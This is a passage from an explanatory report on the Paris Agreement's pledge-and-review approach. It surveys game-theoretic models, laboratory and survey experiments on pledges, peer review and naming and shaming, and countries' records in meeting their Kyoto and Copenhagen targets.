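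In a second paper, *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick, July 2025), leaders are free to mislead. Honest leaders want what the typical voter wants, while "captured" ones also serve an interest group such as the fossil fuel industry. Each sends the organisation an ambitious or an unambitious plan, which takes no effort to write. If voters took ambition as a sign of honesty, captured leaders would write ambitious plans too. Honest leaders would then want to set themselves apart, even by promising less, and captured leaders would copy them again. This stops only when both kinds send ambitious plans equally often. Voters then learn nothing from the plans, and leaders make the same effort as they would without the agreement.

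Better reporting of the pledges doesn't help, because the pledges themselves are uninformative. Melnick suggests that international organisations should instead help voters see what their governments have achieved. In his model, though, leaders work hardest when voters see results fairly well but not perfectly, because at either extreme a little more effort hardly changes the chance of re-election.

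Neither model includes a penalty for breaking a pledge. Melnick and Smith (2025) add one in *Shaming Paris*. A Green party and a Brown party compete for office, and climate action is more costly for Brown. The party in power sets the national pledge, an election follows, and the winner decides how much climate action to take. If the winner falls short of the pledge, other countries shame it.

Suppose Green would like to cut 100 units, Brown 50 and the typical voter about 67. Shaming is damaging enough that Green would keep any pledge up to 200 and Brown any pledge up to about 120. If Green is in power, it pledges 100. Brown would keep that pledge if it won the election, so Green gets the policy it wants whoever wins. If shaming were less damaging, Brown might keep pledges only up to 80. A Green party that cared only about policy would then pledge 80, because Brown would ignore anything higher.

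If Brown is in power and cares only about winning, it pledges 200. Voters can see that Green would deliver all 200, at great expense to them, while Brown would accept the shame and cut 50. The typical voter prefers 50 to 200, so the pledge helps Brown win. Other countries see an ambitious target set by a party that never meant to meet it. Harsher shaming can make this worse, because Green would then keep an even larger pledge and Brown could use that to frighten voters more. But when shaming is mild, making it harsher can push a Brown party that cares only about winning towards what the typical voter wants.

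Melnick and Smith introduce their argument with a British example. In December 2020 Boris Johnson's Conservative government pledged to cut emissions to at least 68 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030. Less than three years later another Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, delayed the deadlines for ending sales of new petrol cars and phasing out gas boilers, hoping to present his party as cheaper than Labour. This fits part of the model, but it doesn't show that Johnson set the target to trap Labour. Labour won the 2024 election anyway, in a campaign dominated by other issues.

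### Why the models disagree

The most important difference between Kydd's model and Melnick's is whether one country's best choice depends on what others do. In Kydd's model it does, so good news about a partner can lead to cooperation. Melnick rules this out to isolate domestic politics. In his models, learning that a neighbour is doing its part cannot lead a leader to do more, so publicity cannot bring the benefit its supporters most often claim. His assumption may be close to the truth for climate policy, if Bodansky was right to doubt that many governments would adjust their efforts to those of others. It would be a poor assumption for two countries that arm because they fear each other.

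Harstad's more hopeful result depends on someone being able to reject a pledge. Rejection was plausible in 2015, when the treaty needed consensus and governments remembered how a handful of objectors had stopped the Copenhagen accord from being adopted. Since then, each new NDC has gone into the registry without anyone else's approval. A government that trims its pledge today risks criticism but not a delay to the agreement. The model therefore explains the first round of Paris pledges better than the later ones.

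The models also differ on who has to keep the pledge. In the example with ten countries, a government that expects to face the review itself may respond to a higher risk of embarrassment by pledging less. Melnick and Smith find that pledges never shrink as shaming becomes more damaging, because in their model a government can also use a pledge against a rival who may be in power when the review comes. This situation is more realistic when deadlines are long. Johnson's government set Britain's 2030 target almost ten years ahead, and he left office within two years.

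Finally, Melnick's results require voters to pay attention to international pledges and learn something from them that they would not otherwise know. His models leave out the climate targets that leaders also announce at home. An international report does little to reduce a leader's incentive to impress voters who already know where the leader stands, and nothing if voters never hear of the report. In the latter case, it can influence the leader only through other governments or the campaigners and officials who read it.

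## What laboratory experiments found

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened if governments had never signed the Paris Agreement, but they can test the effect of review in laboratory climate negotiations. They randomly divide volunteers into small groups, give them real money and a reason to free ride, and let only some of the groups review one another. If those groups then behave differently from the rest by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the review.

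Most of these experiments use a public goods game. Each player can keep some money or put it into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares out equally. The incentives are the same as in the example with ten countries, so purely selfish players would contribute nothing. Real players usually start by contributing a fair amount, and many are "conditional cooperators", who contribute as long as others do. When they find others are giving less, they cut back, and contributions fall from round to round.

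### Grades for promises and actions

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, modelled the Paris process with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of five. Each player received five black poker chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red ones worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Players also had a fund, €19 in most groups, that they could lose but not spend. At the end, a computerised spinning wheel set a threshold between 50 and 100 chips. If the group had contributed less than that, every member lost €20 in a "catastrophe".

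Until the group has contributed 50 chips, contributing a red one is a waste, because it costs its owner €1 and returns only €0.25 to the five players combined. Beyond 50, each chip also lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, which is worth €0.40 to each player. A red chip then brings the group €2.25 but its owner only €0.45, so the owner still earns more by keeping it. Each player would get €24 if everyone contributed everything, and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything.

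Each player first proposed a group target, and the middle proposal became the target. Players then pledged a number of chips each and contributed in two stages, seeing one another's choices after each step. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and the instructions did not mention climate change. Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw the average grades, which had no effect on earnings. Depending on the group, the grading came after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end.

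In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Players without a review proposed an average target of 79 chips. A review after the pledges or at the end raised that average by about 13 chips, and pledges were also higher with a review. A review after the pledges or midway made no significant difference to contributions. With a review at the end, contributions were 19 per cent higher than without one, which cut the risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. But if the review had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

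Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that a review is more likely to change targets and pledges than contributions. This conclusion needs some caution because they had only nine or ten groups in each version, and the groups' contributions ranged from 25 to 95 chips, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect on contributions. With a review at the end, contributions rose by about the same percentage as proposals, but the increase in contributions is much less certain.

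The grades depended on what players could see. Before anyone had contributed, higher pledges earned better grades. Midway through, grades depended only on contributions. At the end, players who had pledged more got worse grades than players who had contributed the same amount but pledged less. Players who knew that a final review was coming did not pledge less, though this grading would seem to give them a good reason to pledge cautiously.

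Successful groups differed from failed ones mostly in their early contributions. Eleven of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, which gave them at least an even chance of avoiding catastrophe, and six contributed 50 or fewer. In the first stage, players in the successful groups contributed 12.6 chips on average, compared with 5.8 in the failed groups. The failed groups had an average of 1.7 members who gave five chips or fewer at that stage, compared with 0.1 in the successful ones. The other members of the failed groups then cut back as well.

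Governments also differ in how much emissions cuts cost them, and they often learn the cost only after they have pledged. In *Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior*, Koch (2024) describes an experiment with 780 students in Hamburg that added both complications. In groups of four, each player made one pledge and then contributed up to 20 units in each of five rounds. Each unit gave every group member 0.5 points and cost its contributor either 0.6 or 1.8 points. In some versions, players gave one another school grades for their pledges and for their contributions in each round.

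The review raised average contributions from 9.0 to 11.8 units when costs were unequal and players knew them in advance, and from 10.3 to 13.7 when costs were equal but nobody knew them when pledging. It made no significant difference when costs were equal and known, or when costs were unequal and players learned them only after pledging (10.6 units without a review and 11.9 with one). This last situation is the most like climate policy.

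In the groups with unequal costs, players gave the same grade for the same contribution, even though ten units cost one player 6 points and another 18. The Paris expert review has a similar weakness, since a country that makes a greater effort can look worse. When players instead stated their pledges and contributions as costs, the graders gave high-cost players more credit for the same number of units, but contributions stayed about the same. In the published version of the study, *Making and breaking promises*, Koch and Lange (2026) are sceptical that peer review can sustain voluntary cooperation.

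### Pledges that are easy to keep

In these games, players mostly promised more than they delivered. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, found the opposite problem. They recruited 371 participants at the National University of Singapore for a game of "public bads", in which players harm the group by producing rather than help it by giving. In groups of three, each player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 points per unit. Production also created a risk of a disaster that would wipe out a player's earnings for the round. The risk, as a percentage, was the square of the group's total production divided by 100, so 50 units meant a 25 per cent risk and 100 units made disaster certain. Selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, with a 60 per cent risk. The best level for the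 group was 19.2 units each, with a 33 per cent risk.

The groups played three rounds without any agreement and then 15 more under one of six sets of rules. Where the rules included pledges, players promised every three rounds not to exceed a certain level. The group accepted or rejected the pledges by majority vote, and each player then decided whether to join. In some groups, members who broke their pledge paid 8 points for every unit above it. In some groups, players also shifted reputation points between the other two members after each round, and the experimenters had a tree planted in the name of whoever finished with the most.

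| | Average production | Average pledge | Joined | Kept the pledge | Pledged less than they had been producing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Pledges only | 23.6 | 25.4 | 85% | 90% | 33% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 25.7 | 89% | 94% | 16% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 26.3 | 80% | 98% | 19% |
| Pledges, fines and peer evaluation | 23.6 | 26.0 | 67% | 96% | 13% |

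None of the rules reduced production. Most players joined and nearly all of them kept their pledges, but the average pledge allowed more than the average player produced, so keeping a pledge generally didn't require producing less. Fines improved compliance but had no effect on production, because players could avoid them by pledging a high limit or not joining. The fine was large enough that production would have fallen to the best level for the group if everyone had joined and made an ambitious pledge.

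Peer evaluation did no better. Players gave more points to those who produced less, but those who lost points did not then cut their production. Ambitious pledges were rarer with peer evaluation, which would be consistent with people pledging less to avoid criticism, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Most of the earlier experiments that Del Ponte and colleagues reviewed had similar results. Non-binding pledges usually left contributions unchanged, and disapproval from other players had either no effect or a modest one that faded. But Goeschl and Soldà (2024), in *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas*, call the evidence inconclusive. Carlsson, Ek and Lange, in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, found that non-binding pledges made groups more likely to reach a threshold, particularly when the result depended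 on the smallest contribution. In such a game one player's shortfall can waste everyone else's money, so a player who expects the others to contribute enough has more reason to do the same. This situation is closer to Kydd's model, in which trust can be enough for cooperation, than to ordinary free riding.

### Cooperating without getting exploited

Pledges worked much better when players could reject them. Lippert and Tremewan ran a simplified version of Harstad's bargaining model in Auckland. Players in each pair started with 12 units each, and every unit contributed gave both players 0.75. Each ended up with 12 if both kept everything and 18 if both contributed everything. In the ordinary version, players contributed without pledging first. In the pledge version, each player named a contribution, saw the other's and voted. If both accepted, the pledges took effect automatically. Otherwise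 nobody contributed and each got 12. They played 20 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time.

Contributions averaged 2.6 units in the ordinary version and fell over time. In the pledge version they averaged 5.5 and held steady, even though 30 per cent of the pairs failed to agree and so contributed nothing. Purely selfish players would have pledged 2 units at most.

Lippert and Tremewan suggest that the vote lets conditional cooperators test their partners without risk. In the ordinary version, a player who contributes all 12 units while the partner gives nothing ends up with 9. In the pledge version, the same player can offer 12, see the partner's zero, vote no, and keep all 12. The vote also lets a player punish a less generous partner at little personal loss. If one player pledges 12 and the other 6, accepting would give them 13.5 and 19.5. By voting no, the more generous player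 gives up 1.5 and deprives the other of 7.5.

Lippert and Tremewan also tested Harstad's claim that uncertainty makes pledges larger. In this version, each player received either 6 or 18 if the agreement failed, and players learned which only after pledging. In theory, they should all have pledged the full 12 units in case a partner turned out to gain from refusing, but they pledged 6.2 on average. Lippert and Tremewan suggest the most likely reason is that many players who would have gained from refusing accepted anyway out of kindness, which weakened the pressure to pledge more.

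The researchers conclude that pledge and review of the kind used in the Paris Agreement may be useful. But governments do not vote on one another's NDCs, so a government that pledges a large cut and then sees its neighbours pledge little has to either back out publicly or go ahead alone. The experiment is better evidence for pledges that depend on one another than for the pledges governments make now.

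Players can also limit their risk by moving in small steps. In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) gave each of 368 participants 100 units in each of five rounds. They played in groups of four, and every unit contributed paid 0.5 to each member. Players who made one decision per round contributed 31.5 units on average, while those who could build up their contribution in five steps per round contributed 59.5. A player could start small, see what the others did and then add more, so free riders had less to exploit.

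Gallier and colleagues also tested a ratchet, modelled on the Paris rule that each NDC should go beyond the last. Contributions could not fall from one round to the next. With one decision per round, players started at 21 units instead of 46. Their contributions rose to 36 by the last round, while contributions without the ratchet fell to 11, but the averages over the whole game were about the same. Players who cannot cut back have no defence against free riders, so they start cautiously. Trust was easier to lose than to build without the ratchet, as players who had given more than the rest of their group cut their next contribution by 17 units, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.

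Gallier and colleagues see this as support for more frequent rounds of climate commitments. But their players' commitments were actual payments, not promises, so asking governments for a new NDC every year would copy the successful version only if each NDC came with some real cuts that others could see. The experiment's ratchet was also stricter than the Paris Agreement's, which lets each government decide for itself whether its new pledge goes further.

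### What a broken pledge costs

The four experiments with pledges differ in what happened to players who broke them, how others could retaliate, and whether the same people played together again.

| | Cost of breaking a pledge | Other ways to punish | Do players meet again? | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg | Bad grades | Give less in the second stage | No | Small and uncertain |
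| Koch and Lange | Bad grades | Give less in later rounds | Same group, five rounds | Higher contributions in two of four situations |
| Del Ponte and colleagues | Nothing, lost reputation points or a fine | Produce more in later rounds | Same group, 18 rounds | None |
| Lippert and Tremewan | Nobody can break an accepted pledge | Reject the pledges | Random partner each round | Contributions roughly doubled |

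The groups in Singapore stayed together for 18 rounds and gained nothing from their pledges, while the players in Auckland changed partners every round and doubled their contributions. Repeated contact therefore does not seem to matter most. A plausible explanation is that players in Auckland could not lose out by cooperating, but the games differ in many other ways.

School grades and reputation points are also a mild form of naming and shaming when the players are anonymous. The threat of real exposure had a larger effect in *Shame and honour drive cooperation*, an experiment with groups of six. In some groups, the two least generous players would lose their anonymity after the tenth round. Contributions up to that point averaged $33.80 per group, 53 per cent more than the $22.10 in groups whose members all stayed anonymous. When the two most generous players would be revealed instead,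 contributions were 48 per cent higher than in the anonymous groups.

Reputation also matters more when it affects people's other dealings. In *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, Milinski and colleagues describe a game in which students could pay towards a newspaper advertisement about protecting the climate. They paid substantially more when the other players could recognise them in a second game, where a good reputation could bring help from others. This resembles a small state backing a climate treaty in the hope that its requests for aid will be better received. In both experiments, players' reputations depended on what they gave rather than what they had pledged.

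### From students to governments

Students playing for small sums may not behave as finance ministries do. The players in Singapore earned an average of 10.70 Singapore dollars for half an hour, and those in Hamburg €9.37. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 sources on climate games, nearly all of them experiments. Ninety-two used only students, and just 21 included groups such as policymakers or people in communities affected by climate change.

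Barrett and Dannenberg reply that their experiment can show whether a review makes a difference when everything else is the same, though it cannot predict what will happen after Paris. They add that in some ways a review should work more easily in their game than in the real world, because the game had five players instead of nearly 200 countries, everyone knew exactly what the others had given, and all the pledges were in the same unit. Del Ponte and colleagues similarly argue that penalties that fail in a laboratory are unlikely to succeed between states, where they are harder to enforce.

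Other differences point the opposite way. Del Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that their players' reputations ended with the game, while a country's image is scrutinized more closely and for much longer, with larger consequences. Negotiators also meet face to face and talk for years, but only 17 of the studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed let players communicate. None of the pledge experiments described here included voters, courts or campaigners, so they cannot test the domestic pressure that Keohane and Oppenheimer thought would mostly determine whether the Paris Agreement succeeded.

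Martin and colleagues consider threshold games, like the one in Magdeburg, a good match for treaty negotiations, but they list seven ways in which climate games usually differ from reality. For example, the players have no history with one another, and cooperating usually means handing over money instead of giving up something that pollutes. Two of the studies they reviewed compared how people played with how much they donated for carbon credits, and found that people's choices in the game may poorly predict even their own climate actions outside it.

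The effect sizes are therefore a very poor guide to how governments would behave. The weak response to grades may not apply to governments either, because it depends on how much the players care about who is grading them, and a government may care a great deal about its allies or lenders. The problem of easy pledges is more likely to apply. Students avoided fines by promising only what they were going to do anyway, and a government with its own forecasters can do this more easily.

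## What surveys of voters and climate officials found

Researchers use survey experiments to study voters, who were missing from the laboratory games. Each respondent reads a short scenario about their government and gives an opinion on it. A computer randomly assigns each respondent one of several versions, which differ in one feature, such as whether other countries criticise the government. As in the laboratory, researchers can then attribute a clear difference between the groups' opinions to that feature.

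### Criticism from abroad

Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, surveyed 2,884 American adults in autumn 2018. President Trump had announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, so the researchers could describe a scenario in which it rejoined in 2021 and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. Depending on the version, the government then spent the next few years passing no new laws, laws that cut emissions by 5 per cent, or laws that cut them by the full 25 per cent. Half of the respondents also read that many countries said the US "should be ashamed of itself". All respondents then said whether they approved of what the government had done.

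| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Criticism made a large difference only when the government had done part of what it promised. Tingley and Tomz had expected this, because people with mixed feelings are easier to persuade. Hardly anyone approved of a government that did nothing, so critics had few people left to persuade. A government that had kept its promise could answer its critics well. But people could see a 5 per cent cut as either a decent start or a broken promise, and critics drew attention to the government's failure to do all it had promised.

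Without criticism, a government gained only 9 points of approval by making the full 25 per cent cut instead of a 5 per cent cut. It gained about 30 points if other countries criticised it only when it fell short. Criticism did not make a partial effort less popular than no effort, since 42 per cent still approved of the 5 per cent cut. The pledge was 25 per cent in every version, but a real government could avoid criticism by pledging only 5 per cent, much as the students in Singapore avoided fines.

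It is not clear how much the critics' nationality mattered. The critics accused the US of violating its promises, while respondents who read no criticism had to notice the shortfall themselves. In a further experiment with 2,878 people in January 2021, criticism of the 5 per cent cut lowered approval by 13 to 19 points, and the effect did not differ significantly between critics who were American allies and those who were not. Perhaps respondents reacted mostly to the accusation and would have reacted the same way if it had come from an American newspaper.

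Respondents' own politics mattered more. Criticism of the 5 per cent cut lowered approval 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. When the government had delivered the full 25 per cent cut and other countries still called it too little, approval fell 9 points among Democrats and rose 5 among Republicans.

Tingley and Tomz also tested two possible government replies, each on about 1,200 people. In one, the government said that the other countries were right, apologised and promised to do more, which reduced the damage from 22 points to 8. In the other, it said that foreigners had no right to meddle and were trying to hurt or control the United States. This reduced the damage only to 16 points and backfired among Democrats. An apology is therefore an easy defence, at least at first, and the Paris Agreement gives governments a regular occasion for one, because every new NDC is a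 promise to do more. Tingley and Tomz did not test how long voters would keep accepting apologies from a government that did nothing more.

### How a pledge changes what people want

A pledge can also influence voters before anyone has broken it. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) told 2,230 Americans either that the US had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent within ten years, or that it had refused to join. Respondents then compared three policies in pairs: cutting emissions by 25 per cent, which would add $32 a month to the average household's energy costs; cutting them by 10 per cent, which would add $10 a month; and doing nothing. A later group of 1,248 people read about a pledge of 10 or 30 per cent instead.

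| Share who preferred | No pledge | Pledge of 10% | Pledge of 25% | Pledge of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 25% cut to no action | 64% | 76% | 78% | 69% |
| A 25% cut to a 10% cut | 36% | 28% | 65% | 57% |
| A 10% cut to no action | 74% | 84% | 75% | 71% |

The 25 per cent pledge raised support for the larger cut from a minority to a clear majority of respondents. Tingley and Tomz explain this by saying that respondents had their own views on how much to cut, but also used the government's promise as a reference point for judging each policy. A pledge therefore helped a policy most when that policy would keep the promise and the alternative would break it.

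When the pledge was a 10 per cent cut, the smaller cut was enough to keep it, and support for the larger cut fell from 36 to 28 per cent. The same pledge made people more likely to prefer a 10 per cent cut to no cut, so whether a modest pledge does harm depends on which policies are being considered. The imaginary country that pledged to limit emissions to 90 million tonnes was already heading for 85 million. If its voters reacted like these respondents, the pledge could be worse than none, because it would make a target of 70 million harder to win support for.

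When the government pledged 30 per cent, all three policies broke the pledge, and it separated the good ones from the bad ones less sharply. Support for the 25 per cent cut over the smaller one was 8 points lower than with a pledge of exactly 25 per cent. Tingley and Tomz say that "overpledging" backfired, but support was still 21 points higher than without any pledge, so a pledge that was slightly too large lost only part of its benefit. They did not test a pledge that was far out of reach.

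They advise governments to pledge exactly what they hope to achieve. They also see an advantage in the Paris rule that each NDC should go beyond the last, because a government that can raise its target later has less reason to promise too much now. The advice is hard to follow when the deadline is ten years away and another party may be in power by then.

In another version, with 1,574 respondents and varying prices for the 25 per cent cut, the pledge changed the majority's choice only at intermediate prices, such as $64 a month, where it raised support from 27 to 63 per cent. At $16 a month, 53 per cent preferred the 25 per cent cut to the 10 per cent cut even without a pledge. At $128, most people rejected the larger cut even with one.

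The pledge also raised the share of Republicans who preferred the 25 per cent cut to no action, from 46 to 66 per cent. Telling some respondents that the agreement had no penalties for countries that broke their promises made no difference to their answers. They may have thought it wrong to break a promise whatever the consequences, or expected the country to suffer in some other way. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but under either one a pledge can change opinion without formal penalties.

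In Melnick's models, a pledge can matter to voters only through what they learn from it about their leader. In the survey, voters learned nothing from the pledge about a leader's competence or honesty, but it still changed which policy they preferred.

### Backlash, and respondents outside the United States

Criticism from abroad could also make matters worse. Human rights research summarised by Tingley and Tomz suggests that citizens may take such criticism as an attack on their country's standing and rally behind the government. The leader may then have a reason to break the commitment more openly.

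Spektor, Mignozzetti and Fasolin (2022), in *Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming*, looked for this reaction in survey experiments with nationally representative samples in Brazil. People strongly attached to their nation were more likely than others to reject foreign climate criticism. Williamson reports in a summary of the research, *How citizens’ nationalist sentiments shape responses to foreign climate criticism*, that this was true whoever the critics were and however they put their case. But even strong nationalists gave little support to extreme reactions such as leaving climate agreements.

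Voters who dismiss foreign criticism don't necessarily want their government to do less. If most nationalists in Brazil only dismissed the criticism, it failed to put pressure on the government but did little harm. The American results are similar, since criticism of the 5 per cent cut lowered approval even among Republicans. Spektor and colleagues still want more research into when foreign criticism might lead to popular defiance. One of the most likely conditions is a popular leader who spends months telling voters that foreigners are attacking them, which a survey can't easily reproduce.

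*The Domestic Impact of International Shaming* (Koliev, Page and Tallberg, 2022) compared criticism of the Swedish government's climate policy with criticism of its human rights record. The human rights criticism affected support for government policy more. Criticism had the most effect on people who already favoured climate action, human rights and international cooperation, and a reply from the government seemed to soften the effect of the climate criticism, as the apology did in the United States. In all three countries, foreign critics seem to have had the most influence on people already inclined to agree with them. Their criticism could still matter by making those people more dissatisfied with a government that relies on their votes.

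In 2019, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested whether news that other countries are missing their climate targets weakens people's support for international climate agreements. Their experiment, with more than 6,000 people in the United States and China, found that it did not, according to the OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*. This is good news for the agreement's survival, but it also suggests that a review showing that others are keeping their word may do little to raise public support. Other survey research, cited by Tingley and Tomz, has found that people favour environmental action more when other countries also act. Both findings could hold if people are willing to stay in an agreement with countries that fall short but less willing to pay for large cuts alongside them.

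### From approval to policy

A 22-point fall in approval is large, but many things have to happen before it changes a law. Voters first have to hear the criticism. Tingley and Tomz describe their results as potential effects, meaning how citizens would react if they learned that other countries were criticising their own. If only one voter in five heard the criticism, and those voters reacted as the respondents did, approval would fall by about 4 points nationwide. Real voters would also hear the government's side and other news.

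Next, they have to care enough to act on it. The survey asked about a policy, and Tingley and Tomz acknowledge that the effect on approval of a politician might have been smaller, because people judge politicians on many other things. Respondents also didn't have to pay the $32 a month. Finally, leaders have to respond, but one review of American research that Tingley and Tomz cite suggests that public opinion has only a modest influence on elected officials' climate policy.

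In late 2018, 64 per cent of respondents who had not read about any pledge preferred a costly 25 per cent cut to doing nothing, even as their government was preparing to leave the Paris Agreement. The experiments are good evidence that pledges and criticism can change what people say they want, but they cannot show how often this changes what governments do.

### What climate officials expect

People who help make climate policy may have a better idea of what moves their governments, and two related studies surveyed them. *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg, 2022) examined which pledges governments are likely to keep. According to the OECD, the respondents were 829 climate negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries. They rated how ambitious countries' pledges were given their economic strength, and how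 likely the countries were to carry them out.

The boldest pledges were also rated the most credible, contrary to the common fear that governments will promise a great deal when nobody can hold them to it. UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* reports ratings for eight large countries and the European Union. Europe came first for both ambition and credibility, followed by China, Australia, South Africa and India, while the United States and Brazil came last for credibility. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than any other factor, and the economic costs and benefits of cutting emissions explained little. In Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility*, the researchers describe good institutions as those that keep policy stable over many years, which matters because low-carbon investments take so long to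 pay off.

These are opinions, and there are several reasons to doubt them. The same people rated ambition and credibility, so those who thought well of a government may have given it high marks for both. Officials also have an incentive to overrate their own country, though the researchers promised anonymity to reduce this. According to a commentary from Tsinghua University, respondents expected high compliance from poor countries, which may reflect optimism about receiving climate finance. In Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, Lumkowsky said that the survey ended in 2020, under the Trump administration, and that this partly explained the low American score.

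The ratings also did not correlate strongly with the number of climate laws a country had passed or with the assessments of Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that grades national climate policies. The OECD takes this as a sign that experts know things the indicators miss, but it could equally mean that the experts were wrong.

In the second study, *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement*, Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues (2023) surveyed 910 people with experience of the UN climate talks about whether public criticism works. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77 per cent agreed with using the agreement's transparency rules to compare countries' efforts, and 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to substantially affect climate policy in their own country. Many of them had helped to design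 the agreement, so they may have been inclined to think well of it.

Respondents expected naming and shaming to work best in countries with strong political institutions, a public that worries about climate change, and pledges that were already ambitious and credible. European countries fit this description. They expected less effect in the United States and the least in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China.

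The two studies' findings on China show why credibility and responsiveness to criticism need separate measures. Experts expected China to keep its pledge but did not expect criticism to influence it much. UC San Diego's report on the credibility study attributes the expected compliance of China and other non-democracies partly to less ambitious pledges and partly to administrations that can carry out complex policies. It adds that an economic downturn was helping China.

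Naming and shaming therefore seems to work best where it is least needed, as Keohane and Oppenheimer's remark about redundant international incentives would suggest. Emily Carlton, who worked on the second study, replies that even willing governments can backslide. She says European governments could easily have gone back to coal when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas supplies, but they did not. Public scrutiny may have contributed, but the survey did not test this. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that global cooperation will also need other means of enforcement.

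The respondents wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the United Nations to do the naming and shaming, but earlier research had found that campaign groups and the media were better at it. Carlton points out that international organisations exist to get countries to cooperate and are badly placed to denounce them. The limits on the Paris expert reviewers illustrate this. In a Brookings article, the credibility study's researchers suggest that small groups of motivated governments could review one another's policies in depth instead. They also warn against judging governments by emissions figures alone, because an honest attempt at a difficult policy can fail, and other countries can learn from the failure.

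In 2025, the OECD asked officials and outside experts how far they agreed that climate policies were strict in 2015, in 2024, and in an imagined 2024 without the Paris Agreement. Officials sent 70 responses from 64 countries, and 178 experts took part, most of them academics. The OECD converted the answers to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Officials, who judged their own countries, averaged 46 for 2015, 70 for 2024 and 41 for 2024 without the agreement. The experts, who judged the world as a whole, averaged 36, 52 and 32.

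Both groups thus believed that policies would have weakened after 2015 without the agreement, even though the outside experts thought policies had already grown stricter between 2000 and 2015. They may have imagined that the Paris talks had collapsed, rather than that earlier trends had continued. The questionnaire let respondents decide for themselves what would have happened without the agreement. Most of the government replies were also official, so governments were largely assessing their own policies.

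Officials and experts gave average scores between 63 and 73 for the contribution of peer pressure, where 60 means "somewhat agree" and 80 means "agree". When they compared the agreement with a continued Kyoto Protocol, both groups were slightly more confident that the agreement had produced more ambition and stricter laws than that it had sped up emissions cuts.

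## Whether countries have met their published climate targets

Governments have completed two rounds of emissions targets, one negotiated in Kyoto and one pledged after Copenhagen. A third round is due in 2030. Most countries met their targets in the first two rounds, but an economic collapse, purchased credits and a pandemic account for much of that success.

### Binding targets under Kyoto

In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) compared the final emissions figures for 2008 to 2012 with the targets. All 36 countries that fully participated had complied. Nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Austria, had emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with permits from other countries or credits from projects in developing countries.

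Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than they were allowed to. Shishlov and colleagues attribute about 2.2 billion tonnes of that to "hot air", allowances that former communist countries did not need because their heavy industry had collapsed before the protocol existed. Russia's target, for example, let it emit as much as the Soviet-era economy had in 1990. Without the hot air, the group would still have narrowly complied.

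Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below 1990 levels, but by 2010 they were about 17 per cent above. Under the Kyoto Protocol's penalty, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, with 30 per cent added. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, before anyone could find it in breach. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that buying enough credits to comply would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The perfect compliance record therefore excludes Canada, which was furthest from complying, and the United States, which never joined.

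### The Copenhagen pledges for 2020

The European Union pledged to cut emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. It had cut them by about 24 per cent by 2019, and the pandemic increased the cut to about 31 per cent. China pledged to reduce its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent from 2005 levels and reported a reduction of 48 per cent. Its total emissions still rose by more than half because its economy grew so fast.

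Under the Copenhagen Accord, the United States pledged to cut emissions by about 17 per cent from 2005 levels by 2020. It was going to miss that target until the pandemic closed much of its economy. The Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that emissions fell by 10 per cent in 2020 alone, to 21 per cent below 2005 levels. The country met its pledge in the same year it left the Paris Agreement. Canada made the same 17 per cent pledge and missed it even with the pandemic, cutting emissions by about 9 per cent.

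The pledges were also smaller than scientists had called for. The UNFCCC's draft cover text, which governments failed to adopt at COP31, cites an IPCC finding that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. The draft states that this "was not achieved".

### Progress towards 2030

NewClimate Institute's *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (2025), written with two other research institutes, projects the emissions of 25 large emitters under the policies they had in July 2025. It compares the projections for 24 of them with their unconditional targets, which they have promised to meet without outside help. Egypt, the other emitter, has no unconditional target.

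| Projection for 2030 | Countries |
|---|---|
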